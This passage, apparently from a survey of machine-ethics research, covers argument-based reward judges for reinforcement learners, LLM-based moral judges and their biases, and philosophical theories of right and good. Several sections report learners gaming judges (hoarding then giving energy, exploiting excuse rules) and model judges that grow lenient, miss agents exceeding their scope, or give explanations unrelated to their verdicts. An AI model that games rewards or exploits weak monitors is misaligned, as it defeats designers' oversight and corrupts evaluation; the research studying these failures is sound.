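Action A is at least as good as B on every value, so the learner can discard B. But A is better than C on two values and worse on one, so the scores alone don't determine which is preferable. Averaging doesn't help, since both add up to 13.5. Chaput's method lets each user set a minimum acceptable level for each value, as a percentage of a theoretical maximum. When the learner identifies a dilemma, it asks the user which trade-off to make, and it can reuse the answer in similar situations, such as other mornings with about the same amount of available energy.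 People in different buildings can therefore resolve the same conflict differently. This makes the choice explicit, but it also lets a user give little weight to a value that matters mainly to the neighbours.

### The Jiminy advisor

None of these methods lets a reason based on one value counter a reason based on another. Chaput and colleagues imagine a hospital so short of electricity that it should be allowed to buy from the national grid, despite the rule against doing so. An argument-based sustainability judge could include an argument for this exception. But each value has its own graph, so an argument about patients' safety in one graph cannot attack an argument about the environment in another. Chaput separated the values so that designers could add or remove one without considering how it interacts with the rest.

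Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, put everyone's arguments in a single graph. Their advisor helps a machine choose an act instead of training it with rewards. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal, and has to decide whether to do nothing, alert the parents or call the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system supply norms, each linked to values. From these norms and the facts, the system builds five arguments:

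- **A (parents):** Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, which calls for alerting the parents, and once they know, the home should not call the police.
- **B (the law):** Smoking marijuana is illegal, so the home should call the police.
- **C (manufacturer):** The home should do good to its customers, and so should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **D (child):** If the marijuana is for medical use, one cannot infer that smoking it is illegal.
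- **E (observation):** The marijuana is for recreation.

D attacks B's step from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D's assumption about medical use. Nothing attacks E, so the system accepts E and rejects D. But A and C both attack B, and B attacks them back. The grounded extension therefore contains only E, so the system gives no advice about the police.

Liao and colleagues instead use preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that are free of internal attacks and defend all their members. There are two, $\{B, E\}$ and $\{A, C, E\}$, and the system chooses between them by comparing the values behind each. The example ranks legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers and health.

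Under Liao and colleagues' democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the second set, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. B promotes legality, which outranks every value on the other side, so the home calls the police. Their elitist principle requires only that every value in the first set rank at least as high as some value in the second. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie under this principle.

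As with Robin Hood's principles, the outcome depends largely on how the values are ranked. If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic principle would favour the parents and the manufacturer. But the outcome also depends on which arguments apply. If the marijuana were for medical use, E would not apply, D would defeat B, and the system would accept A and C without comparing any values. An average of the stakeholders' scores could not separate this factual dispute from the dispute about priorities.

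The system can also explain its choice by giving the argument for it and the reasons for rejecting attacks on that argument. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2023) describes a later version with further ways to resolve a dilemma. It can combine the stakeholders' norms, in case their joint expertise leads to an answer. If this fails, it uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in that context. Someone has to write those rules, so the designer still decides which stakeholder prevails in the hardest disputes.

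### Has the learner acquired the judge's values?

After training, a learner has a table of expected rewards for actions in different situations. It has no value supports or moral rules, cannot justify its conduct by citing a principle, and cannot judge a neighbour. In Moor's terms, it is an implicit ethical agent trained by explicit ones.

Even if values are dispositions to act, and reliably sharing energy fairly is the only kind of fairness that matters here, one would need evidence that a learner is disposed to share fairly, and not just to do whatever earns a high score. These dispositions lead to different behavior when a judge's rules misrepresent its value, as the affordability rules do, and in that case the learners did what earned a high score.

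The experiments with changing judges do not settle the matter either. Chaput and colleagues present the learners' ability to adapt as an advantage because society's moral views change, and it does help a designer who wants to update a rule. But a learner that abandons sustainability once the sustainability judge leaves never valued sustainability for its own sake. The published results also consist mainly of the judges' rewards, so the same judges both train and evaluate the learners. The simulator already tracks equality, exclusion and independence from the national grid, and researchers could report these figures before and after training as a separate check.

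A learner may also find a way to score well that the designer did not foresee, which researchers call reward hacking. Chaput imagines a learner that hoards energy at one step and gives it away at the next, so that its reward alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. The judge rewards its generosity at every second step, although the hoarding made the generosity possible. A designer who looks only at the rewards may notice something odd without knowing the cause. The arguments behind each reward show the cause, because "stored too much energy" applies at one step and "gave a lot of energy" at the next.

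The designer can then add an argument, "hoarded energy at the previous step", that attacks "gave a lot of energy", so that the learner no longer gets credit for giving right after hoarding. But someone has to notice the trick first, and the new argument covers only one step. A learner that hoarded energy, waited a step and then gave it away would still get credit. The documentation of the AJAR software, *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, describes a record of how often the judge has accepted each argument. The designer would need the step-by-step history to see the pattern, because a learner that alternates between hoarding and giving can have the same totals as one that hoards all winter and gives all summer.

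Exceptions that make a judge fairer to honest agents can also give a learner something to exploit. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games the norms instead of following them as the designer intended. A learner could game the argument that excuses high consumption if a building has been short of energy for several steps. It could deliberately go short for a while and then consume as much as it liked, with the judge's approval.

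*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) instead describes a judge that corrects the learner's reasons. In its example, an agent on a bridge can hurry to rescue someone from the water, but may push other people off the bridge on the way. If the agent gets its priorities wrong, the judge returns the duty that should have prevailed and the reason for it, and the agent revises its stored theory of which reasons outweigh which. Here one can inspect what the agent has learned. But if the judge later reverses the priority, the agent must do the same, so it still depends on the judge as much as the learners in the power grid do.

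### Where the work stands in 2026

Alcaraz's thesis combines AJAR, the Jiminy advisor and an earlier method called norm-guided reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues its task but gives priority to complying with norms. In the resulting system, π-NoCCHIO, advisors use arguments to decide whether a norm applies in the current context. A large reward for the task cannot simply make up for a violation, as it could with averaging. Alcaraz tested the system in small simulated taxi environments, with norms against speeding and against stopping on the road.

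Writing the arguments by hand is a lot of work, and it is especially hard to list the exceptions and the exceptions to those exceptions. Alcaraz therefore also developed an algorithm that extracts arguments and attacks from data. He acknowledges that there is no guarantee of exactly what a system has learned by trial and error, a limitation that Chaput and colleagues also listed in 2021.

A new project, Ethical Gardeners, is returning to AJAR. Chaput (2026) set out the plan in January in *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*. The project was to design rewards in 2026 using graded argumentation instead of simple counts of accepted arguments. In 2027, it is to explain the rewards through a dialogue and test whether people without special training understand the judgments, which would fill a gap in the earlier experiments.

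The learners in this project are gardeners who plant and harvest flowers on a polluted grid. A rose sells for 10 but reduces pollution only once fully grown, whereas a daisy sells for 2 and starts reducing pollution immediately. Harvesting a flower earns money but stops it from reducing pollution, and planting only the most effective species reduces biodiversity. The objectives draw on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which Chaput uses as stand-ins for moral values because they are already well defined.

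In January, the environment did not yet have argument-based rewards and used ordinary formulas for pollution, income and biodiversity. The project's page, *ethical-gardeners*, says that if agents can learn these stand-ins, they should be able to learn moral values once someone implements them. That may be true of the learning algorithm, but income and pollution are easy to measure, and the inclusiveness judge in the power grid went wrong before any learning, when someone had to turn a value into rules.

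## Moral knowledge learned from cases or written in plain language

Designers have two alternatives to turning a value into exact rules by hand. A program can learn the rules from cases that people have judged, or a language model can apply principles written in ordinary language. Both make it easier to give a judge moral knowledge, but the second makes it much harder to find out how the judge reached its verdict.

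### A monitor for a customer-service chatbot

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks a chatbot's or an employee's answers to customers against a company's code of conduct. Such codes consist largely of abstract principles, such as honesty and confidentiality, and experts can hardly write a detailed rule for every situation where a principle applies.

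The system therefore gets its rules in two ways. Where the code gives a clear procedure, a programmer writes it in answer set programming. The system learns the remaining rules by inductive logic programming. A human expert labels example answers as ethical or unethical, and the algorithm searches for a general rule that separates the two groups. Someone must also specify which terms a rule may contain, so the algorithm can only find reasons that a person has listed as possible.

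In the published example, a customer asks about the features of ProductX and the chatbot replies that ProductX is environmentally friendly. Dyoub and colleagues treat this as unethical because it uses an irrelevant but emotive slogan to win over the customer. The system reaches the verdict as follows:

1. One agent extracts the answer from the chat, and another translates it into the logical statement `environmentally_friendly(productX)`.
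2. The evaluating agent looks up this statement in its stored knowledge, which lists it as a sensitive slogan.
3. It applies a rule that it has learned:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

4. The solver cannot derive that the slogan is relevant, so it concludes that the answer is unethical. A monitoring agent then sends the chatbot a warning.

If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the solver no longer reaches this conclusion. If the system has no suitable rule, the solver returns no verdict. A human supervisor then labels the case, the algorithm learns a rule from it, and the evaluating agent tries again.

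Because of the `not`, the rule treats the seller as at fault by default. Dyoub and colleagues consider this safe, and it may be for customers, but it is unfair to an honest seller. A shop that describes a biodegradable detergent as environmentally friendly gets a warning unless someone has already recorded that the claim is relevant. The system in the example translates only the answer, so it cannot work out relevance from the customer's question. The rule also doesn't check whether the claim is true, so a relevant lie about the detergent would pass.

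This is a blind judgment, made without information about what the chatbot believed or intended. There is little evidence that the monitor works. Dyoub and colleagues tried the prototype on very few examples and reported no accuracy figures. The translator could handle only simple sentences. The researchers named the shortage of judged examples as a main obstacle and set up a website to collect more.

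### Five moral outlooks in one model

A language model can read a description of an act without translation. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses one to score the acts of a learning agent, as symbolic judges did in the power grid. The agent first learns its task without any moral reward. It then trains further on a reward that combines a moral score for its act with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour it learned first.

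The model's prompt describes five moral outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. It then describes the agent's situation and tells the model to put all its confidence in one outlook. The model reasons about what to do and divides a total belief of 1 among the available acts. Running one such prompt for each outlook produces five sets of beliefs.

To combine them, Dubey and colleagues borrow a method that engineers use to merge readings from several sensors. It begins by measuring how much each pair of outlooks disagrees:

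$$D(m_i,m_k) = H\left(\frac{m_i+m_k}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(m_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(m_k)$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_k$ are the beliefs of two outlooks. $H$ is entropy, which is zero when all the belief is on one act and highest when the belief is evenly spread. $D$ is zero if the two outlooks have identical beliefs. The remaining steps are:

1. Average each outlook's disagreement with the other four. Its credibility is the inverse of this average, scaled so that the five credibilities add up to 1.
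2. Multiply each credibility by $e^{H(m_i)}$, which gives more weight to outlooks that are less certain, and rescale to get the final weights.
3. Use these weights to compute an average belief in each act.
4. Combine this average with itself four times by Dempster's rule, a formula for pooling evidence. If all the beliefs are about single acts, this is the same as raising each average to the fifth power and rescaling.

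Suppose a driving agent can change lanes to rescue someone or stay where it is. Four outlooks mildly favour changing lanes, and the fifth strongly favours staying:

| | Change lanes | Stay | Credibility | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4/17 | 0.239 |
| The fifth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/17 | 0.042 |

The four agree perfectly, so their average disagreement is a quarter of the fifth outlook's, and each is four times as credible as the fifth. The weighted average belief is 0.58 for changing lanes and 0.42 for staying. The last step turns these into 0.83 and 0.17, which the agent receives as the rewards for the two acts. An unweighted average of the five outlooks would have been a tie.

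The reward of 0.83 is higher than the belief of any single outlook. That would be reasonable if the five outlooks each gave some independent evidence for the same conclusion. A later journal version, *AMULED*, describes them as independent "sensors", but all five sets of beliefs come from the same language model, so they may share its mistakes.

The comparison with sensors has a deeper problem, because a moral outlook that disagrees with four others may be right about something they miss, whereas a thermometer that does so is probably broken. In the example, the fifth outlook loses almost four fifths of the weight it would have in a plain average, partly because it disagrees and partly because its judgment is highly certain. The same would often happen to a deontological outlook that firmly forbids an otherwise attractive act. The formula also fails if all five outlooks agree exactly, because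 it then divides by zero.

### Milk, babies and grandmothers

Dubey and colleagues tested the system on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. The grid contains five crying babies and six sleeping babies. The robot soothes a crying baby or wakes a sleeping one by passing through its square. In the second, an agent drives on a five-lane road for 300 time steps. Its main goal is to avoid collisions, but it should also change lanes as little as possible and rescue grandmothers trapped in the traffic.

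The system was compared with an agent that had no moral training, an agent with a hand-written moral reward, and an agent that learned from "human" feedback. The "human" feedback came from programmed policies that followed ethical rules, not from people.

The hand-written reward worked best in the milk task. It gave the robot one point for each crying baby it soothed and took one away for each sleeping baby it woke. The model-trained robot did almost as well, and better than the one with simulated human feedback, though it did not always find an ideal path.

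In the driving task, the hand-written reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane. The agent with this reward rescued the most grandmothers, but it changed lanes excessively and had many collisions. The agent with simulated human feedback rescued about 10 on average, with about 4 collisions. The model-trained agent rescued more than the feedback agent and neglected its driving less than the agent with the hand-written reward, but it had more collisions than the agent without moral training. The result is evidence against the values 400 and 20 more than against hand-written rewards in general.

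The outlooks also led to different conduct when Dubey and colleagues used them one at a time. The consequentialist outlook favoured inaction in traffic and led to fewer rescues, which is surprising for a theory that judges acts by their results. When they prompted the model only to behave as a moral agent, the robot woke more sleeping babies and soothed fewer crying ones than under any of the five outlooks.

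Dubey and colleagues did not have people judge whether the agents' conduct was acceptable, and they leave that test to future work. The prompts also supplied part of the moral judgment. In the milk task, they instructed the model to consider whether each move would disturb sleeping babies or pacify crying ones, so the model did not have to work out that babies mattered.

### Model judges in groups

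The five outlooks never discuss anything with one another. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that discussion between models can make their verdict more utilitarian, though a designer might expect it simply to make the verdict better.

Six models rated how acceptable an act was, from 1 to 7, in a series of moral dilemmas. Each model worked alone or in a group with one or two copies of itself. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to reach agreement, then each copy gave a final rating in private. In "personal" dilemmas, someone directly harms one person to benefit others, for example by pushing a person to their death to save five. In "impersonal" ones, the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch.

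Groups found harmful acts more acceptable in personal dilemmas, with an effect of 0.594 on the log-odds scale. This multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. If a model working alone rated an act at 5 or more a third of the time, a group would do so nearly half the time. The effect was 0.712 for pairs and 0.572 for groups of three, a difference that was not significant. There was no significant change in impersonal dilemmas. Every model shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts:

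| Model | Effect of being in a group (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Groups of people shift in the same direction as the models. A study of human groups attributed this to greater attention to consequences, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues attribute the models' shift to weaker respect for norms in some cases and greater impartiality in others. The evidence for impartiality is confusing because they report that it rose when they pooled the models, yet their individual estimates are negative for five of the six models. The evidence on harm is clearer, since five of the six models became significantly more willing to endorse harming someone as a means to a good end.

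These results show that a panel's verdict depends on whether its members talk first. They do not show that the groups' verdicts were worse, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. For example, a panel might have to judge a rescue robot that pushed one person into danger to save five. If the same pattern holds, the panel will be more lenient after a discussion than its members were before it, though nobody has learned anything new about the robot. A designer could record each member's verdict before the discussion and treat any large shift as a warning. Keshmirian and colleagues also found that the prompts and the mix of agents can strengthen or weaken the effect.

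Adding more judges helps less if the judges are closely related. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared four model judges on the non-moral question of where an agent's task went wrong. The judges fell into two families, one that tended to pick early steps and one that picked late steps or found no mistake. Because judges in the same family shared a bias, their agreement made them look more reliable than they were.

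### Expected verdicts and sound reasoning

A judge can give the verdict that people expect without having good reasons for it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May calls the ability to produce appropriate outputs "moral performance" and reserves "moral competence" for producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

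Most research has measured performance. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 33 asked the models for justifications, and three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Only one required the models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

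Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this last omission matters. They asked six models and a group of ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a model.

The first experiment used 12 published stories, which tend to make the moral issue obvious. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features, and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop, from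 0.14 above the human answers to 0.35 below them on a log-odds scale. At those scores, assessors would have preferred its answer to a human one about 53 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second.

The reversal is real but modest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers favoured the people by picking the best of several human answers to each story. The assessors were members of the public, so the experiment measured which reasoning people found better, which may not be the reasoning that was sound. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else by this standard.

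Even so, the results matter for an artificial judge, because it has to find the morally relevant features of another agent's conduct itself. The record of a day's work might contain thousands of harmless steps and one email that reveals a patient's illness. A judge that reasons well about confidentiality is of little use if it overlooks that email.

May also co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* with Haas, Bridgers and Manzini on how to test for competence. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates reasoning without understanding. To address this, May describes testing models on unfamiliar cases and varying the details. For example, a competent judge would find a lie more acceptable if it protected a surprise party, but not if it were told on a Monday.

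### Judging agents by written rules

By 2026, researchers were using language models to check other agents' conduct against written rules, and some had compared the results with human judgments. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment when under pressure to reach a goal. Five people and a model judge assessed 100 records of agents' actions. The people were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those, including all 57 violations.

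The judge did worse on the disputed records. It wrongly reported a violation in 9 of the 26 records that most of the people considered acceptable, though in 8 of those 9 at least one person had also seen a violation. It usually identified the offending act as well. For 70 of the 74 records that most of the people judged to be violations, at least three of the five people had independently marked one of the actions the judge cited.

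Model judges also do well when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model decided whether 90 chatbot responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour. The model agreed with a person 86.7 per cent of the time, close to the 88.9 per cent agreement between two people.

Results were much worse on a benchmark of customer-service agents, a setting close to that of the 2021 monitor. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a model judge's errors were mostly in the agents' favour. Adding the full policy document to its prompt made little difference, and the judge still passed all 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early. None of the four evaluation methods agreed with the human labels on policy compliance more often than a trivial rule that called every agent compliant. The human labellers also found compliance hard to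 judge, and agreed less about it than about the study's other two questions.

Judges may be this lenient partly because they have to apply many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules, a simplified version of those OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each judge decided whether the AI's response broke any of the rules, and also judged each rule separately, without seeing most of the others.

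In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but flagged none when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the model, 65 to 79 per cent of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and almost all the differences were towards leniency in the full set. The affected rules included some that OpenAI ranks highest, such as acting within an agreed scope and trying to prevent imminent harm. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its overall verdict differs from the one implied by its separate judgments. By this measure, the judges were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations when given two rules and 40 to 80 per cent when given all 57.

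Part of this increase may come from the measure, which counts the whole set as violated if the judge finds a violation in any separate check. If a judge raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of these checks, the chance of at least one false alarm over 57 independent checks is $1 - 0.98^{57}$, or about 68 per cent. A lenient overall verdict may therefore be correct. There were no reference answers to settle which verdict was right, and some of the largest shifts were in style, such as being concise.

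Random error does not explain the consistent shift towards leniency on individual rules as easily. Perhaps a judge that sees all the rules lets one excuse a breach of another. People do this too, and it is the purpose of a theory of the right. Robin Hood's program does it with a ranking that anyone can read, while a language model may apply an unwritten one.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues tried three remedies. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict helped three models but made two others worse. Training one model to match its own separate judgments reduced its inconsistency from 71 to 38 per cent. They also had a model rewrite the rules to remove ambiguity. The two best versions stated which rules take priority. They changed the judge from inconsistent to consistent in about a fifth of all conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent in 4 per cent.

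### Logical judges and model judges compared

The great advantage of a language model is that it can judge a wider range of cases. It can assess the advice about melatonin without anyone having defined "melatonin", "child" or "regulated advice" in logic. The chatbot monitor can judge only what its translator can parse and its rules cover. But when no rule applies, the monitor returns no verdict, so a supervisor knows that a person needs to decide. A language model will usually produce a verdict even when it lacks enough information.

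Logical judges are more consistent than models because the same facts and rules always lead to the same result. They can still be consistently wrong, as the affordability judge in the power grid was. Models can change their verdicts for no good reason. According to UAB Reporter, researchers have obtained opposite answers to the same moral question by asking for a short open response instead of offering multiple choices. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates a model's answers into logical formulas so that a reader can see exactly where they conflict. In one example about library funding, a model's answers include praise for equal access to resources but also the claim that favouring the busiest branches could be justified on utilitarian grounds.

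The two kinds of judge differ most in how the stated reason relates to the verdict. When the chatbot monitor gives irrelevance as its reason, that reason is a step in the computation, and without it there is no verdict. A model's explanation is more text from the same model and may have little to do with what determined the verdict. Dubey and colleagues saw this in the milk task. The model sometimes noted that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would go against the model's moral goals, then moved right anyway to get closer to the milk, even though moving up would have brought it just as close.

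An explanation that fits the verdict is therefore weak evidence. In the study of 57 rules, the judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response. Someone reading only that response would not have known that the same judge reached different conclusions about the same rules when it saw them one at a time.

The judge's stated reason may also leave out something that influenced it. In the simulated society of *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, the prompt for judging another agent includes the judge's family membership, its existing trust in others, and a record of what the other agent did. The judge then writes one or two sentences of evaluation. If it condemns a stranger for taking food but excuses a relative for the same act, it may mention only the food.

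People are not fully transparent either. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tradition in moral psychology in which people's moral judgments are typically quick, emotional intuitions. A related theory holds that explicit reasons often follow immediately afterwards. But a model is easier to test than a person, because a researcher can give it the same case many times and change one detail. A judge that condemns the chatbot because its slogan was irrelevant should withdraw the verdict when the customer has asked about the environment, and keep the verdict when only the product's name changes.

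A designer could also combine the two methods, using a language model to translate and a logic program to judge. The 2021 monitor could then handle ordinary conversation, and its verdicts would still follow from rules that people can read. But the language model would have to determine whether "environmentally friendly" is a sensitive slogan and whether it is relevant to the customer's question, and those two answers would largely settle the verdict.

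## Which normative theories the frameworks encode, and how faithfully

The rules that a logical judge applies to the facts have to express some view of morality, whoever supplies those facts. Cointe and colleagues hold that their model can represent virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Whether it does depends partly on its two organising terms, the good and the right, which philosophers use differently.

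### The right and the good in philosophy

The philosopher John Rawls thought that a moral theory's structure depends largely on how it defines and connects the right and the good. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, he says the connection is simplest in theories such as utilitarianism, which derive the right from the good. His own theory instead gives the right priority, so a greater good for many people cannot make it right for a few to lose their freedom. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) argues that this priority still leaves room for ideas of the good that are not purely instrumental.

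Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, makes a similar point about individual duties. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. If the right act is the one that produces the most good, we must break the promise. Ross thinks that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. He agrees that some things, including virtue and knowledge, are good in themselves and that we have a duty to produce them, but he considers this only one duty among several.

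A consequentialist can reply by counting kept promises as part of the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology accepts that such a theory is possible but still classes it as consequentialist, because under that theory someone should break one promise if this got other people to keep two. A typical deontologist would forbid that.

### Duties inside the theory of the good

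The 2016 model of Cointe and colleagues places "killing a human is immoral" in the theory of the good, which matches neither Ross's view nor a consequentialist's. Ross would place a duty not to kill under the right, because it concerns what people must not do. A consequentialist would treat the rule as a rule of thumb, derived from a separate account of which outcomes are good.

Its theory of the right instead reconciles morality with the agent's desires and abilities. Cointe and colleagues base this idea on a definition of ethics they credit to the philosopher Paul Ricoeur.

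This division suits cases like that of the starving orphan, but its drawback is that a normative theory can enter the model through both the moral rules and the principles, and the two may disagree. An agent could have a strict rule against stealing and also put Robin Hood's principle desFst, which ignores morality, at the top of its ranking. It would then rob anyone it wanted to, and a deontologist would hardly call a rule that a wish can override a prohibition.

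### Moral rules as prima facie duties

Ross's theory offers a more charitable reading of the model. For Ross, a prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act our duty if no other feature were morally significant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic ones: to keep promises, to repair wrongs we have done, to return services, to promote the general good and not to harm others. Our actual duty depends on all the act's morally significant features. On this reading, the model's moral rules state prima facie duties, and its ethical principles determine the actual duty by weighing them.

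The format can represent much of Ross's theory. One act can fall under several prima facie duties that conflict, just as the trading agents judged a trade in EDF shares both moral and immoral. Ross also thinks that a duty does not vanish when another outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help a person in distress feels compunction and owes something to the person they let down. Similarly, the Robin Hood program can still list an act as immoral after a principle has approved it, and a programmer could add a rule that such acts call for amends. The format can even handle duties that arise from past acts, because the situation in a moral rule may include a belief such as "I promised Paul".

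The reading fails in Ross's difficult cases, where one duty conflicts with another. Robin's ranking mostly weighs morality against desire, and none of his six principles weighs one moral rule against another. The trading agents had the same limitation, since they rejected any trade that betrayed even one value.

Other researchers have ranked the duties themselves, as in the example of the uncrewed aircraft. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar agent based on a version of Ross's theory, with a fixed order of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property".

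But Ross did not believe in a fixed order. He thought that promises normally come before helping others, except when the promise is trivial and the help is very important. Suppose Robin has promised to meet Marian and finds Paul lying injured in the road. If promises always rank first, Robin walks past Paul, but if helping always ranks first, he breaks his word to Marian even when someone only needs help with the shopping. To avoid both mistakes, he would have to judge how much each duty matters in the situation. Ross compares this to judging the beauty of a poem, and says "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion". A programmer could replace the ranking with numerical weights, but Ross would probably have doubted any formula.

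### Generous acts and generous people

Cointe and colleagues say that a virtue approach uses general rules about values, such as "being generous is good", and give Robin's rule about generous acts as an example. These rules assess acts, but many virtue words describe motives. Ross points out that "fidelity" strictly means a disposition to keep promises because one has made them, and that English has no general word for simply keeping them. Rawls, discussing Aristotle, describes just people as having a steady and effective desire to act justly as part of their character.

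If generosity works the same way, Robin is not generous. He has no desire to give to Paul, and gives only because giving satisfies his duty principle. He is closer to Kant's idea of a good person, since Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because morality requires it.

The format allows a partial repair. The situation in a value support can include desires as well as beliefs, so a programmer could write:

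$$\langle\langle give(\alpha), \{belief(poor(\alpha)), desire(\neg poor(\alpha))\}\rangle, generosity\rangle$$

Giving now promotes generosity only if the giver also wants the recipient to stop being poor. This excludes Robin and a merchant who gives purely for publicity. It still includes a merchant who would like Paul to be better off but gives for the publicity, because the tuple records the desire but not whether it motivated the gift.

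It also doesn't indicate whether the desire is steady. The images that trading agents form and the model in which agents learn from exemplars both cover many acts, but neither includes motive. Charisi and colleagues leave character-based ethics aside because it does not specifically address whether individual actions are moral.

### A list of prohibitions and Kant's test

Deontology seems to suit the model better. Cointe and colleagues cite a code for journalists, who should deny favoured treatment to advertisers, and this duty is easy to write as a moral rule. Their principle of avoiding whatever a moral rule forbids also captures an important deontological idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists want each agent to obey a norm rather than maximise how often everyone obeys it. An agent with this principle and a rule against lying will not lie, even to prevent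 ten other lies.

Kant's theory, however, contains a test for what to prohibit. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) summarises its two main versions. In the first, we consider what the world would be like if the act were a universal law. The second requires us to treat other people always as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

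Lying to get out of a difficulty fails the first version of Kant's categorical imperative. If everyone lied in such situations, people would know it and nobody would gain by lying. To determine this, a program would need to know the purpose of the lie, simulate a society in which everyone lies for that purpose, and check whether lying still achieves it. The moral rules of the 2016 model do none of this. Rautenbach and Keet note that implementing deontology as Kant intended would take a great deal of computation.

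A programmer could carry out the test by hand and store the results as a list. The list might match Kant's verdict on every act it includes, but it wouldn't cover acts that nobody had thought to include. A bare list is a better model of a professional code. It also suits divine command theory, which Rautenbach and Keet represent by the Ten Commandments, because the theory's only justification for the commandments is that they are God's word.

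### Consequences without amounts or chances

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the consequentialist approach with a rule from the French code of medical ethics that physicians must refrain from any act likely to discredit their profession. The rule identifies acts by their likely effects, but it is still a prohibition. A consequentialist would also weigh the discredit an act would bring against the good it would do, and might well approve of a doctor who embarrasses the profession by exposing a dangerous treatment.

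Finding the act that does the most good requires knowing how much good each act does. The 2016 model is qualitative, so Robin's program counts a penny for Paul the same as a year's food. Consequentialists usually need probabilities too. Suppose Robin can give Paul 10 coins, or spend them on a venture with a 10 per cent chance of bringing Paul 200. The venture is worth 20 coins to Paul on average, so it is better if only the expected number of coins matters. The 2016 model cannot compare the two options.

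Some consequentialists do not demand the best outcome, only one that is good enough, a view known as satisficing. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, encode a version of it. An agent sets a minimum for each of its values and accepts a state of affairs only if it meets every minimum. In their example, the agent requires at least 1 for value Q and at least 2 for value P:

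| State of affairs | Q | P | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The agent then looks for actions that bring about acceptable states and remove unacceptable ones. This adds degrees, but p1 would fail even if it scored 100 for Q, because a gain in one value never makes up for a shortfall in another. Utilitarians routinely allow such trade-offs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a general problem with satisficing, which is that any choice of minimum may be arbitrary.

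### Four linked models

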